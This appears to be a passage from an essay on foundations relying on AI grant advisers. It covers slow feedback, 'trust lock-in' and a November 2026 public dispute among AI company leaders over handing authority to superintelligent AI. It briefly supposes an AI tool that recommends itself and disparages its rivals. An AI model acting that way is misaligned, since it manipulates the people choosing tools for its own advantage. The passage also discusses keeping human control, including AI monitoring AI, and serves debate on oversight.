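This matters because AI can't also do the evaluation reliably. Where outcomes arrive late, human judgement may be the only check that doesn't depend on another model. The foundation could pay for some evaluation itself. Forethought suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives concentrate on testing tools publicly, since this may be cheaper than building them.

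The other danger is that early trust may become permanent, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust a tool more when it is widely used. A mediocre tool that arrived first could stay dominant, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. Forethought thinks this may happen without anyone intending to deceive, because companies want to keep their customers.

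Delayed feedback makes lock-in more likely because AI advisers gain reputations before their results are known. An adviser released in 2027 could have 50 foundations as customers by 2028, a year before anyone knew how its first grants had turned out. By 2029 those foundations might have trained their staff on it and rewritten their application forms to suit it. A better adviser released that year would have no results yet to persuade them to switch from one they already knew.

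Forethought isn't sure that holding back would help, because some tool will be first regardless. If careful developers wait, a careless one may take the early lead. Forethought would rather developers make their tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can see how the tools reach their conclusions and can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. For a grant adviser, that could include publishing its dated forecasts and the model version behind each one.

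### The November 2026 dispute

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about much larger decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, provided it can do so safely.

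The argument for delegating decisions to AI, as Mills describes it, begins with performance. If AI can clearly cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so means more people will die. Supporters make a comparison with self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show that they are safer. In February, Dario Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases, but that there would also be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

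Other leaders objected to any handover of society's future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said losing all control over their future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" to people. This objection applies even if AI makes good decisions, because a society may want to govern itself even if a machine would govern it better. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

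Amodei rejected the Axios account the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes better decisions than democracy, and that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. He distinguished governing from doing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports automating many tasks but would limit some uses, including AI that builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products.

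Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stands by its story and suggests that the leaders may disagree less in practice than their language implies. Amodei's post explained an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but didn't mention the February interview. Still, both sides now say publicly that AI shouldn't govern, and both sell systems that complete larger and larger tasks.

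The distinction between governing and completing a task is clearest when feedback is good. Self-driving cars make huge numbers of similar trips, crashes are immediately obvious, and people know how often human drivers crash. A new drug takes years to test, but a trial can show whether it works before most patients take it. The five questions would put choosing which research to fund much closer to governing than to driving, even though it looks like a task. Nobody can run a trial of a whole research programme beforehand, and over decades funding choices help shape the society people live in.

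A society could also hand control to AI without choosing to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take increasing control of companies and governments. People hold this view because they think the shift is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus.

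Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the Axios framing is uncharitable to Anthropic and that Amodei's post matches his earlier public statements. But Mowshowitz also thinks that no AI company has a workable plan to keep people in charge of superintelligent systems, and that the only clearly better course is not to build them. Nobody has seen such systems yet, and some researchers at these companies disagree with him. One of them, Boaz Barak, thinks people could keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, though not on the current path.

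Gradual delegation is hard to notice from inside one organisation. Each of the 50 foundations could answer the five questions carefully, limit its exposure to 4 bad grants and still help let one model decide which fields of research receive money. A foundation that knows only its own 80 grants can't calculate the total. The model's developer could, if it counted the funders asking for the same kind of advice.
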